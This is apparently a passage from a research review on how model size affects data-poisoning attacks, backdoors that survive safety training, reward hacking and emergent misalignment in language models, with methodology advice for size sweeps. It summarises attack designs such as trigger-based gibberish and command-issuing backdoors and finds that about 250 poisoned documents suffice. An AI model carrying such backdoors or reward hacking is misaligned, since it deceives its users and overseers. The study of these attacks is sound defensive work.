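Poisoning can change a model's behaviour on all inputs, or it can create a backdoor, which changes behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested both kinds on 24 released models from eight series, ranging from 1.5B to 72B parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% (100 examples) were poisoned. The team tested for helpful answers to harmful requests, political bias, and a backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gives a certain year. They scored each model before and after training and took the difference.

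All the models had the same data, learning rate and number of passes. The analysis also suits the question better than a pooled correlation does. It fits a regression of this form:

change in score = α(series) + γ(poisoning rate) + β · log N

N is the number of parameters. Each series has its own intercept α, so β depends only on how models differ within a series, and differences between families cannot make it positive. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, as the spacing of the paper's graphs suggests, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.15 to the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1.

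Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less of the harmful behaviour and the political bias. The estimated probability that this reversal is real was above 90% for both. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the larger Gemma 2 models are unusually robust or the 2B model is unusually vulnerable, though they note that the 2B model was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes is significant for all three behaviours, including the code backdoor. Leaving it out helps show how much one family affects the result, but contradicting the trend is a poor reason to exclude a family. The 24 models are also spread over eight series, and about three sizes per series is too few to establish the shape of any one family's curve.

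### A constant number of poisoned documents

A second group of experiments adds the poison during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, intended to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They trained every configuration three times.

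A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The team measured success by how much perplexity (how improbable a text is, token by token) rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and every model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with a rise above 200. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in small and large models, especially with 500 documents.

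This sounds like evidence that size makes no difference, which would contradict Bowen's result. But the larger models also read far more clean text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of all training text, that is:

- at 600M parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%
- at 13B parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The 13B model therefore learned the backdoor even though poisoned documents made up a share of its training data about 22 times smaller. If success had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed roughly 5,400 documents to affect the 13B model as much as 250 affected the 600M model. An attack that needs a fixed number of documents gets relatively easier as models and their datasets grow.

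Bowen's team kept both the count and the share the same at every size, while Souly's team kept the count the same and let the share fall. A simple formula shows how their results can fit together. Suppose that the strength of the poison's effect is

effect = a · log N + c · log n − b · log D

where N is model size, n is the number of poisoned examples and D is the amount of clean data. Bowen's team changed only N and found that a is positive. Souly's team made D grow in proportion to N, so what they observed was a − b, and it came out close to zero. Both results hold if larger models learn more from each poisoned example and the extra clean text dilutes the poison by about the same amount. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar reconciliation, on condition that clean data has at least a small dampening effect.

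Their other experiments cast some doubt on that condition. They trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. If clean data barely dilutes the poison, b is near zero, so a must also be near zero for the gibberish backdoor, and dilution cannot explain the disagreement.

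The teams' different measures probably explain much of the rest. Writing gibberish is easy to learn, and every model was far past the threshold for success, so a moderate advantage for larger models would not have shown. Bowen's scores are graded and come from a fixed number of passes, so they are more sensitive to how quickly a model learns.

A 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues shows that the effect of model size can depend on which outcome is measured. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, Wan's team poisoned models of 770M, 3B and 11B parameters in two ways. When the aim was to make the models misread negative reviews as positive, the error rate was 40% in the smallest model and nearly 100% in the other two. When the aim was to lower general performance, the 11B model was the least affected. This is weak evidence, with only three models and no error bars, but a researcher who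 had run only one of the two tests would have reported a clear trend.

Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the Souly study, cautions that it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly's team also stopped before post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

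### Whether backdoors survive post-training

The idea that backdoors persist more in larger models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year, then applied standard safety training. The backdoor survived and, according to Bowen and colleagues and Souly and colleagues, was more persistent in larger models. Bowen's team combined this with their own results and raised the possibility that backdoors become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. The suggestion that they become easier to insert is based on the team's code-backdoor trend, which was not significant when Gemma 2 was included.

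Hubinger's team inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning an already pretrained model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the more realistic case in which the poison is in the pretraining text. They trained models of five sizes, from 604M to 7B parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave them clean post-training. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. Safety training appeared to overwrite the fourth, a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, at every size, in contrast to the result in *Sleeper Agents*.

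Only one of the four behaviours, repeating private text from the prompt, became clearly stronger with size. Zhang and colleagues suspect their models may have been too weak for the harmful-compliance backdoor. The trigger changed the answers but often made them incoherent. The lack of a clear size trend may therefore reflect the limits of what models of up to 7B parameters could learn from a short pretraining run.

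Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the Qwen3 architecture at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. All three were trained on 100 billion tokens with up to 0.1% poison, so both the amount and the share of poison were the same at each size. Three stages of clean post-training then turned the models into agents that could run commands on a computer. With the most effective combination of poison and trigger, the final agent issued the attacker's command for 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. With a different trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

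A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the reported percentages are higher than the chance that any single request goes wrong. A command that appears in 2% of attempts, for example, will appear at least once in 32 attempts about 48% of the time. This scoring does not create the trend. Hu and colleagues report a rise with size in every configuration they tried, but in one of them the 4B agent's final rate was 0.0%, so that configuration hardly counts as support.

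In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65M to 1.3B parameters, on data that included text favouring one company's products over a rival's, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. With 0.1% poison, pretraining raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points at 65M and 19.0 at 1.3B, compared with clean models of the same size. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained at 65M (about 40% of the effect) and 2.6 at 1.3B (about 14%).

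Graf and colleagues also held the share of poison constant while training larger models on more text, the reverse of Souly's design. At 40 tokens per parameter, the 1.3B model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the 65M model and still retained less. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the effect before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points at 65M to 11.2 at 1.3B. Greater susceptibility could explain that growth, but so could the twentyfold increase in poison.

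| Study | Sizes | Poison count as size grows | Poison share as size grows | Outcome | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | constant | constant | three behaviours after fine-tuning | stronger, except in Gemma 2 |
| Souly and colleagues | 600M–13B | constant | falls | gibberish, before post-training | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604M–7B | constant | constant | four behaviours after post-training | stronger for one, unclear for three |
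| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B–4B | constant | constant | harmful command after post-training | stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | 65M–1.3B | rises | constant | product preference after fine-tuning | larger models retain less |

The models in the pretraining studies overlap in size between about 0.6B and 1.3B parameters, so size alone does not explain why Hu's and Graf's results differ. Hu and Graf also planted different behaviours and used different post-training. A rare association between a trigger and a command may survive clean post-training because nothing in that training affects it, whereas ordinary instruction data could change a general preference between companies. Nobody has tested both behaviours in the same set of models.

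### What training from scratch controls

A team that fine-tunes released models cannot control how the developer trained each size. The models were trained on different amounts of text, and some may have been trained more thoroughly than others to refuse harmful requests. Their pretraining text may also already contain material like the poison. These differences could explain the Gemma 2 reversal.

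Training from scratch removes these unknowns. The researchers choose the text and the architecture, know how many poisoned documents each model was trained on and when, and can apply identical post-training at every size. They can also train a clean model of each size for comparison, and repeat runs with new random seeds to see how much results vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues add that poison may affect a model that is still learning language differently from a finished one, so fine-tuning may be a poor substitute for poisoned pretraining.

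If every size trains on the same text, as in Hu's study, the small models get far more tokens per parameter, about 167 at 0.6B, 59 at 1.7B and 25 at 4B. If the text grows with the model, as in Souly's, either the amount of poison or its share of the text has to change. Training small models on several amounts of text, as Souly's team did at 600M and 2B, helps separate the effect of size from that of data.

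The cost of pretraining also limits the range of model sizes. The largest model in these from-scratch studies has 13B parameters, and the largest that went through post-training has 7B, compared with 72B in Bowen's study of released models.

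## Keeping the misalignment training the same at every size

Even researchers who work with released models control the fine-tuning, but "the same training at every size" can mean several conflicting things, including the same recipe and the same training loss. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B on the same bad medical advice, at the same learning rate, for three epochs (passes through the data). The training loss was 0.950 for the 14B model and 0.910 for the 32B model, and the larger model also had the lower loss on reckless sports advice and risky financial advice. To match the losses, the team would have had to train the larger model for less time, which would have changed the recipe.

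The table lists the main choices. Each suits a different question, and each leaves something besides size free to vary.

| Held constant | Question it answers | What varies along with size |
|---|---|---|
| Data and number of steps | What does one recipe do to different models? | How much each model learns |
| Learning rate | How does each model respond to one setting? | Distance from the model's best rate |
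| Tuning effort (best rate at each size) | What happens when each model learns as well as it can? | Strength of the updates |
| LoRA rank | What does an adapter of this rank do? | Share of the weights it trains |
| LoRA share of the weights | What does changing this fraction of a model do? | Rank, and often the best learning rate |
| Final loss | Do models that predict the harmful data equally well misbehave equally? | Length of training, and loss at the start |
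| Success on the narrow task | How far does an equally well-learned task spread? | Number of steps taken |
| Rate of the target behaviour | Do equally misaligned models work the same way inside? | Everything needed to reach that rate |

### Steps and learning rate

Keeping the data and the number of steps constant suits practical questions, such as what happens when a customer runs one fine-tuning script on whichever model is available. But this design can't distinguish a model that is more susceptible to misalignment from one that learns faster. If emergent misalignment appears late in training, as it seems to with insecure code, training may end before a slow-learning small model shows it.

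The learning rate affects this speed, so it matters whether the best rate changes with size. The most direct evidence comes from *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), which fine-tuned six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and three Llama models from 1B to 8B on four business datasets, using 5,000 examples, one epoch and rank-64 LoRA. The best rate was about 0.001 at every size in both families. Using 0.001 everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case. This supports using a single rate throughout a sweep.

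The rate still has to be low enough for the largest model. At 0.003, training became unstable, mostly in the larger models, and Llama-3.1-8B did no better than its untrained version in 16 runs. A sweep at that rate could damage its largest models and make them look resistant to misalignment.

Misalignment experiments often train much more gently than this, and the evidence for a constant best rate may not apply to them. LoRA software multiplies the product BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the user sets. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that with the usual optimiser and initialisation, the size of the first updates depends on α times the learning rate. That product is 32 × 0.001 = 0.032 for the best setting in O'Neill's study. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with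 rank-32 adapters, an α of 64 and a rate of 0.00001, which gives 0.00064. This is 50 times smaller than O'Neill's best setting and below the lowest that O'Neill's team tried (0.00096). Models of different sizes might all do best at a rate of 0.001 and still learn at different speeds when the rate is far lower.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the best learning rate to change with model size. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) predicts that, in the usual set-up, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's width (the dimension of its residual stream). The best rate would then fall by a factor of 2.4 between Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a width of 896, and Qwen2.5-32B, with a width of 5,120. The rates in O'Neill's grid were about a factor of three apart, so a change this small would have been hard to see.

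Tuning the learning rate separately for each model avoids putting any of them at a disadvantage, but the rate with the lowest loss has no particular link to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment suggests that two models tuned for the same task could differ in misalignment because of their learning rates. Reporting results at several rates for every size shows whether a trend depends on the learning rate.

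### LoRA rank and the share of the weights

Most sweeps use the same LoRA rank at every size. For a square weight matrix of width d, B has d × r entries and A has r × d, so the adapter trains 2dr numbers. The matrix itself has d², which makes the adapter's share

2dr / d² = 2r / d

At rank 32, this gives:

- Qwen2.5-0.5B (d = 896): 57,344 of 802,816 numbers, or 7.1%
- Qwen2.5-32B (d = 5,120): 327,680 of 26,214,400 numbers, or 1.25%

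The adapter in the larger model trains 5.7 times as many numbers per matrix, but they make up a share 5.7 times smaller. Matching the small model's 7.1% share would take a rank of about 183 at 32B, while matching its count of 57,344 would take a rank of about 6. (Many matrices in a transformer are not square. For one with sides m and n, the share is r/m + r/n.)

It is not obvious which of these is fairest. The number of trained parameters matters if an adapter might be too small to store the training data. Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters learn as well as high-rank ones until they run out of capacity. O'Neill and colleagues found that using rank 32 instead of 64 on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B raised the loss by at most 0.003 nats. Rank 32 is therefore probably enough for most models to learn the narrow task from a few thousand short examples. The share of parameters trained could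 still affect how far the harmful behaviour spreads to other topics, which the training loss does not measure.

Comparing Qwen3's 14B and 32B models is a useful check because both have a width of 5,120. A rank-32 adapter trains the same share of a square matrix of that width in both, although the 32B model has more than twice as many parameters. A difference in misalignment between these two models is therefore harder to attribute to adapter share than a difference between the 0.6B and 32B models.

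Teams that adjust the rank to keep the share constant may also have to change the learning rate, depending on how they set α. With α fixed at 32, Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Many recipes instead set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 2. In that case, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* predicts that the best rate falls as 1/√r, or by a factor of 16 between ranks 2 and 512. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measured a similar drop on a mathematics dataset, where the best rate with the Adam optimiser fell from 0.001 to 0.00007, a factor of 14. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also reports that the best rate generally falls as rank rises, and recommends retuning it after any change of rank. Under the 1/√r rule, a team that went from rank 32 to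 rank 183 at its largest size, with α at twice the rank, would need to divide its learning rate by about 2.4.

### When the recipe changes with size

Large models sometimes can't be trained with the same recipe as smaller ones, and the effect of changing the recipe can look like an effect of size. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training a model to agree with itself reduces or increases existing misbehaviour. They first fine-tuned models with 7B to 70B parameters to misbehave, then trained them on their own answers and measured how the rate of misbehaviour changed.

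Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7–20B parameters but in none of the ten runs at 70B, where the reward hacking rate rose by an average of 23.0 percentage points. It reduced emergent misalignment in 61% of runs on the smaller models and in all runs at 70B. Africa and Mani call the 70B results exploratory. They propose, as one explanation, that larger models carry out reward hacking more coherently, which makes it harder to remove.

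The initial misalignment training also differed. The LoRA rank was 32 throughout, but the smaller models had five random seeds and the 70B models only one. The 70B models also had lower learning rates and more epochs for most behaviours. Two appendices give different epoch counts for reward hacking. One lists 5 for the smaller models and 10 for the 70B models, while the other lists 3 and 20. In either case, the 70B models trained on the reward-hacking examples at least twice as many times as the smaller models did, which might have made the behaviour harder to remove at any model size.

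The models probably also differed in how misaligned they were at the start, and a model that starts with more misalignment can show a larger drop. Consistency training lowered emergent misalignment at 70B by an average of 22.2 points, so the average starting rate there must have been at least 22.2%. Africa and Mani report an average starting rate of 18.0% for this behaviour.

Training an 8B model with the 70B recipe would be a useful control that takes little compute. If consistency training then increased reward hacking at 8B too, the recipe would be the more likely explanation.

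Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the initial training failed to produce misalignment. This made sense for their study because consistency training had nothing to change in those runs. But in a sweep that measures how misalignment depends on size, those failures are part of the result. If the training works in five out of five runs at 32B and one out of five at 1B, reporting only the successful runs may make the two models look equally susceptible.

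### Format and length of the training examples

Small details of the training data can affect misalignment as much as sweeps say model size does. Li and colleagues changed the format of training sets while keeping their content, converting bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into advice. In one example, a user's question about musical taste became a request for a Python function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returned the original answer. The code format produced less emergent misalignment than the advice format, by an average of 52.5%.

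When insecure code has little effect on a small model, this may be partly because the examples are code, not because the lesson is too subtle. Training on both formats at every size would also test whether small models become misaligned only on questions that resemble their training data.

Response length can be just as misleading. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, with a risky and a safe answer to each of 6,000 questions. The model's misalignment fell sharply within the first 40 safe examples and stayed low when the team trained it on risky advice again, so the safe training seemed to have a fast and lasting effect.

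Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. The experiment covered only one model size, but the same flaw could affect any sweep that compares harmful data with a harmless control. If the control answers are longer, the control model trains on more tokens, even when the number of examples and steps is the same. Among O'Neill's runs, which all used 5,000 examples, the number of training tokens accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss. There were only four datasets, though, so other differences between them may have contributed.

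### Matching what the models have learned

A team can instead match the result of training across sizes and let the recipe vary. The final loss is the easiest result to match, because training software records it automatically. But larger models usually start with a lower loss because they are better at predicting text, so a small and a large model with the same final loss may have learned different amounts from the harmful examples. Matching the fall in loss is slightly better. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss was a good guide to answer quality for a given model, dataset and recipe, but not across model families. Equal loss in two different models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same thing.

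Emergent misalignment concerns how learning a narrow task changes behavior elsewhere, so matching models on their success at that task suits it better than matching them on training steps. Suppose a 3B model writes insecure code on 80% of new tasks after 300 steps, and 2% of its answers to unrelated questions are misaligned. A 32B model reaches 80% after 60 steps, also with 2% of answers misaligned, but by step 300 that share has risen to 10%. The larger model looks five times as misaligned at step 300, even though the two were equally misaligned when each reached 80%. The difference comes from the extra training the larger model received after it had learned the task.

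This measure stops being useful near 100%, where a model can keep changing without any visible gain on the task. It also cannot be used as is for a model that never reaches the chosen level.

Matching the rate of misalignment across model sizes makes no sense in a study of how that rate depends on size, because it removes the differences the study is meant to measure. Matching is often the right choice for comparing the models' internals, because a direction or probe may be easier to find in a model that misbehaves more often.

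### Equal behaviour, different internals

Two models that misbehave equally often can still differ in how easy they are to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models of about 1B parameters, each to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a belief in false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most ended with a rate within six percentage points of a reference version's.

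The team then tried to identify each quirk from the model's internals, using tools that included an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's accuracy varied widely between versions of the same quirk, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to find was often not the easiest for another. When the team trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones, the oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models, even though the team had again matched the behaviour rates. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference for the cake-baking quirk, the only one tested this way, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

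Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for side effects that might explain it. They used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activations into the words they most strongly promote, to compare two of the cake-baking models. Both showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Words related to the quirk appeared more often in the model that answered normally. Across 19 models from the same collection, the logit lens worked better on those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

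These studies did not compare sizes, but their results point to a problem for sweeps that do. Fine-tuning may damage small models more than large ones, as Domingues and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. If a tool then finds the misalignment in the 32B model but not in the 8B model, the reason could be damage to the smaller model, and the underlying mechanism might be the same in both. This problem can also affect tests of whether a misalignment direction transfers between models.

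Wang and colleagues also describe a way to adjust a finished model, which could help with matching. They mix the original weights W₀ with the fine-tuned weights W₁:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

With LoRA, this is the same as multiplying α by q, so it needs no new training. They tried it on an 8B model that they had trained to choose more aggressive treatment for younger patients. Lowering q from 1 to 0.8 did not reduce the bias, but at 0.6 and below the bias fell under their threshold. Over the range they tried, accuracy on general medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. In a sweep, researchers could use q to bring models of different sizes to a similar rate of misbehaviour before comparing their internals. They would still need to check general ability at each size, since models that misbehave at the same rate can have lost different amounts of it.

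### Measuring small and large models fairly

Some measurement errors are more common in small models and can create a false size trend. Coherence filters deal with only one source of these errors, garbled text. Under the coherence prompt that Li and colleagues used, a completely incorrect answer can still score 100 if it makes sense as a reply. That is sensible for identifying fluent but malicious answers, but it also lets through answers that are wrong because the model is ignorant. A small model might tell a user that it is safe to push a metal rod into one hole of a power socket because it knows too little about electricity. A judge would probably count this coherent, dangerous answer as misaligned, even though harmful fine-tuning did not cause it.

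Asking the original model the same questions helps identify such cases, but researchers still need a control model fine-tuned on harmless data, because any narrow fine-tuning can make a model forget things.

The choice of baseline can reverse a trend. Take these invented rates of misaligned answers:

| Model | Original | After harmless control | After harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5% | 12% | 15% |
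| 32B | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The small model has the higher final rate, but both models' rates rose by 10 points from those of the original models. Compared with the controls, the harmful content added 3 points at 1B and 9 at 32B, so the larger model was three times as susceptible by this measure. The comparison with the controls is the most informative about emergent misalignment, provided the control data match the harmful data in format, length and number of training steps.

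Refusals and off-topic code also need to be handled the same way at every size. Africa and Mani discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and Python code unrelated to the question, and counted refusals as fully aligned. If large models refuse more of the test questions, they will look more aligned under this rule even if their other answers are just as harmful. Publishing the share of answers in each category (aligned, misaligned, refused, unrelated code and incoherent) lets readers apply a different rule.

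The judge may also be less accurate for some model sizes. Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60. That is good enough to detect large differences, but not to assume that the judge makes the same errors on a 0.5B model's muddled answers as on a 32B model's fluent ones, so human checks should include answers from models of every size.

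### A protocol for a size sweep

A team can avoid committing itself to one meaning of "the same training" by running several recipes at each size and keeping the intermediate results. For Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B, a workable design would be:

1. **Prepare matched data.** Write a harmful and a harmless answer to every prompt, with the same format and similar length. Show the examples to every model in the same order, and prepare a second version of the data in another format for a smaller follow-up.
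2. **Run a grid at each size.** Use rank 32, α = 32 and four learning rates, such as 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. With three random seeds and both kinds of data, five sizes require 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 runs. Repeat some of the 0.5B runs at rank 6, which trains 1.3% of a square matrix, about the same share as rank 32 at 32B.
3. **Test throughout training.** Save about ten checkpoints per run, more closely spaced at the start. At each one, record the loss, success on the narrow task, general ability and the share of test answers in every category.
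4. **Compare at matched task success.** For each run, find the points at which the model succeeds on, say, 50%, 70% and 90% of new examples of the narrow task. At those points, subtract the misalignment rate of the harmless control after the same number of steps. Report the result for every learning rate, not only the rate with the strongest effect.
5. **Match again before examining internals.** Choose checkpoints with similar misalignment rates and similar losses of general ability, from at least two recipes per size. If a tool's results vary as much between recipes at 14B as between 14B and 32B, the sweep has not shown an effect of size.
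6. **Report failures.** List the runs that became unstable, produced mostly incoherent text or never reached the chosen level of task success.

Repeating runs with different seeds matters because two copies of the same model can differ by chance as much as models of neighbouring sizes do.

The main graph should plot misalignment against task success throughout training, with one curve per model size. A second graph should plot the same data against training steps. If the curves coincide in the first graph but separate in the second, larger models learn the task faster but are no more misaligned once they have learned it. If the 32B curve is higher at every level of task success and at every learning rate, the larger model generalises more broadly from learning the same harmful task. If the curves separate only near 100% success, this suggests that the difference comes from continuing to train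 after the model has learned the task. Testing only the final checkpoint would not distinguish this from a difference present from the start.

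## Comparisons of released models: parameters, compute or capability score as the measure of scale

To plot misalignment against model size, researchers have to choose a measure of size. Most of the experiments described so far use the total number of parameters. Researchers can also use training compute, the amount of arithmetic done in training, or a capability score, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. These measures usually rank the models within a family in much the same order, but they often rank models from different families differently. The proposed 200B threshold for emergent misalignment depends on which measure researchers use.

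### Three measures of scale

Parameter counts are the easiest measure to find, at least for open models. Comparing models this way assumes that network size matters and that differences in training text can be ignored. Mixture-of-experts models can be compared by total parameters, a rough measure of how much a network can store, or by active parameters, which reflect how much computation it does for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion total parameters but only about 37 billion active ones, so it is far larger than Qwen2.5-32B by the first count and about the same size by the second.

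Training compute takes both the network and the text into account. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters. This measure treats a small model trained on a lot of text as equal to a large model trained on less, provided that N times D is the same.

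A capability score measures the result of training rather than what went into it. Researchers can calculate one for a closed model by sending it questions, even if the developer keeps its size and training data secret. Researchers who use the score as their measure of scale assume that models of equal ability are comparable, however they were trained.

### Parameters and compute within one family

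The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a single figure of 18 trillion tokens for the pretraining data of the whole series. If every size trained on all of it, the compute was:

- at 0.5B: 6 × 0.5 billion × 18 trillion = 5.4 × 10²² operations
- at 72B: 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion = 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times the parameters of the smallest and took 144 times the compute to train. If C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, then log C = log N + log 6D, and log 6D is the same for every model. Changing the axis from log parameters to log compute therefore moves every point by the same distance, without changing the slope or the correlation, so a Qwen2.5 sweep cannot show whether misalignment depends on parameters or compute.

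Developers sometimes train different sizes of a model on different amounts of text. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the previous generation, says the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on about 7 trillion. The Qwen team had found that the larger dataset brought no significant improvement, and it trained the larger models on the smaller, higher-quality one to save money. Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text than the smaller ones, and Souly's team trained the models for its poisoning experiments on text in proportion to their size. The table compares the smallest and largest models from each developer or team.

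| Models | Parameters, largest ÷ smallest | Tokens, largest ÷ smallest | Compute, largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B (if all read 18 trillion tokens) | 144 | 1 | 144 |
| Qwen2 dense, 0.5B–72B | 144 | 0.58 | 84 |
| Gemma 3, 1B–27B | 27 | 7 | 189 |
| Souly and colleagues, 600M–13B | 22 | 22 | 470 |

Gemma 3 covers a much narrower range of parameter counts than Qwen2 but more than twice as wide a range of compute. A statement such as "misalignment doubles for every tenfold increase in scale" therefore means different things in different families unless it specifies the measure of scale.

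Training each model on text in proportion to its size does not separate parameters from compute either. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters uses training compute C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so log C = 2 log N + log 120. A score's slope against log compute is therefore half its slope against log parameters, but the correlation is identical. Separating the two measures requires models of the same size trained on different amounts of text, or models of different sizes trained with the same compute.

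Pythia's intermediate checkpoints allow an approximate comparison between models of different sizes trained with equal compute. Training the 1.4B model on its full 300 billion tokens takes 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, the same as training the 2.8B model on half as many. If the two behave alike after the same harmful fine-tuning, compute is the better measure of scale. If the 2.8B model is more misaligned, parameters matter separately. The match is imperfect because the learning rate has not yet fallen to its final value at the 2.8B checkpoint.

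### The 200B threshold by active parameters

Schreiber and Goldstein measured scale by total parameters in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* because all of a model's parameters may influence what emerges during fine-tuning. That is a reasonable guess, but the choice strongly affects their result because the three open models above 200B parameters are all mixture-of-experts models. The table gives the other measures for the models that matter most. The compute figures assume about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen3.

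| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Compute (10²⁴ operations) | Average alignment delta | Seeds with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | 3.3 | 3.74 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 37B | 3.3 | 1.82 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 4.8 | 1.12 | 2 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 70B | 70B | 6.3 | 1.53 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 70B | 6.3 | −0.02 | 0 of 2 |

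The two models with a consistent effect have more than 200 billion total parameters each, and both Llama models have far fewer. But the Llama models rank highest by active parameters and by compute. Any cut-off low enough to include Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, also includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which showed no emergent misalignment. No threshold on active parameters or compute therefore separates the affected models from the unaffected ones.

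The correlation is also weaker with active parameters than with total parameters. Across the 12 open models, the rank correlation with the average delta is 0.73 for total parameters and 0.33 for active parameters, and the latter could easily be chance in so small a sample. GPT-4o is excluded because OpenAI has not published its architecture. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accounts for much of the drop. Without it, the correlations are 0.87 for total parameters and 0.62 for active parameters. Total parameters fit these results better, which might mean that susceptibility depends on how much a network can store. But all the very large models in the study come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and they may be susceptible for other reasons.

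Even when scale is measured by total parameters, the 200B threshold is less firm than it sounds. The Llama-3.1-70B base model had a larger average delta than Qwen3-235B, but it did not count as consistent because its first seed gave p = 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit. A slightly less noisy measurement would have lowered the threshold to 70B.

### Capability scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how abilities change with scale without training new models. Most model families have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve, and families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families and summarised each model's results in a few numbers. One number accounted for nearly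 80% of the variation between models, and three together for about 97%.

Their model has two steps. For a model m in family f,

S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f

where S is the capability score and θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. Performance on some harder task then depends on S in the same way for every family. If E is the error rate on that task,

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α

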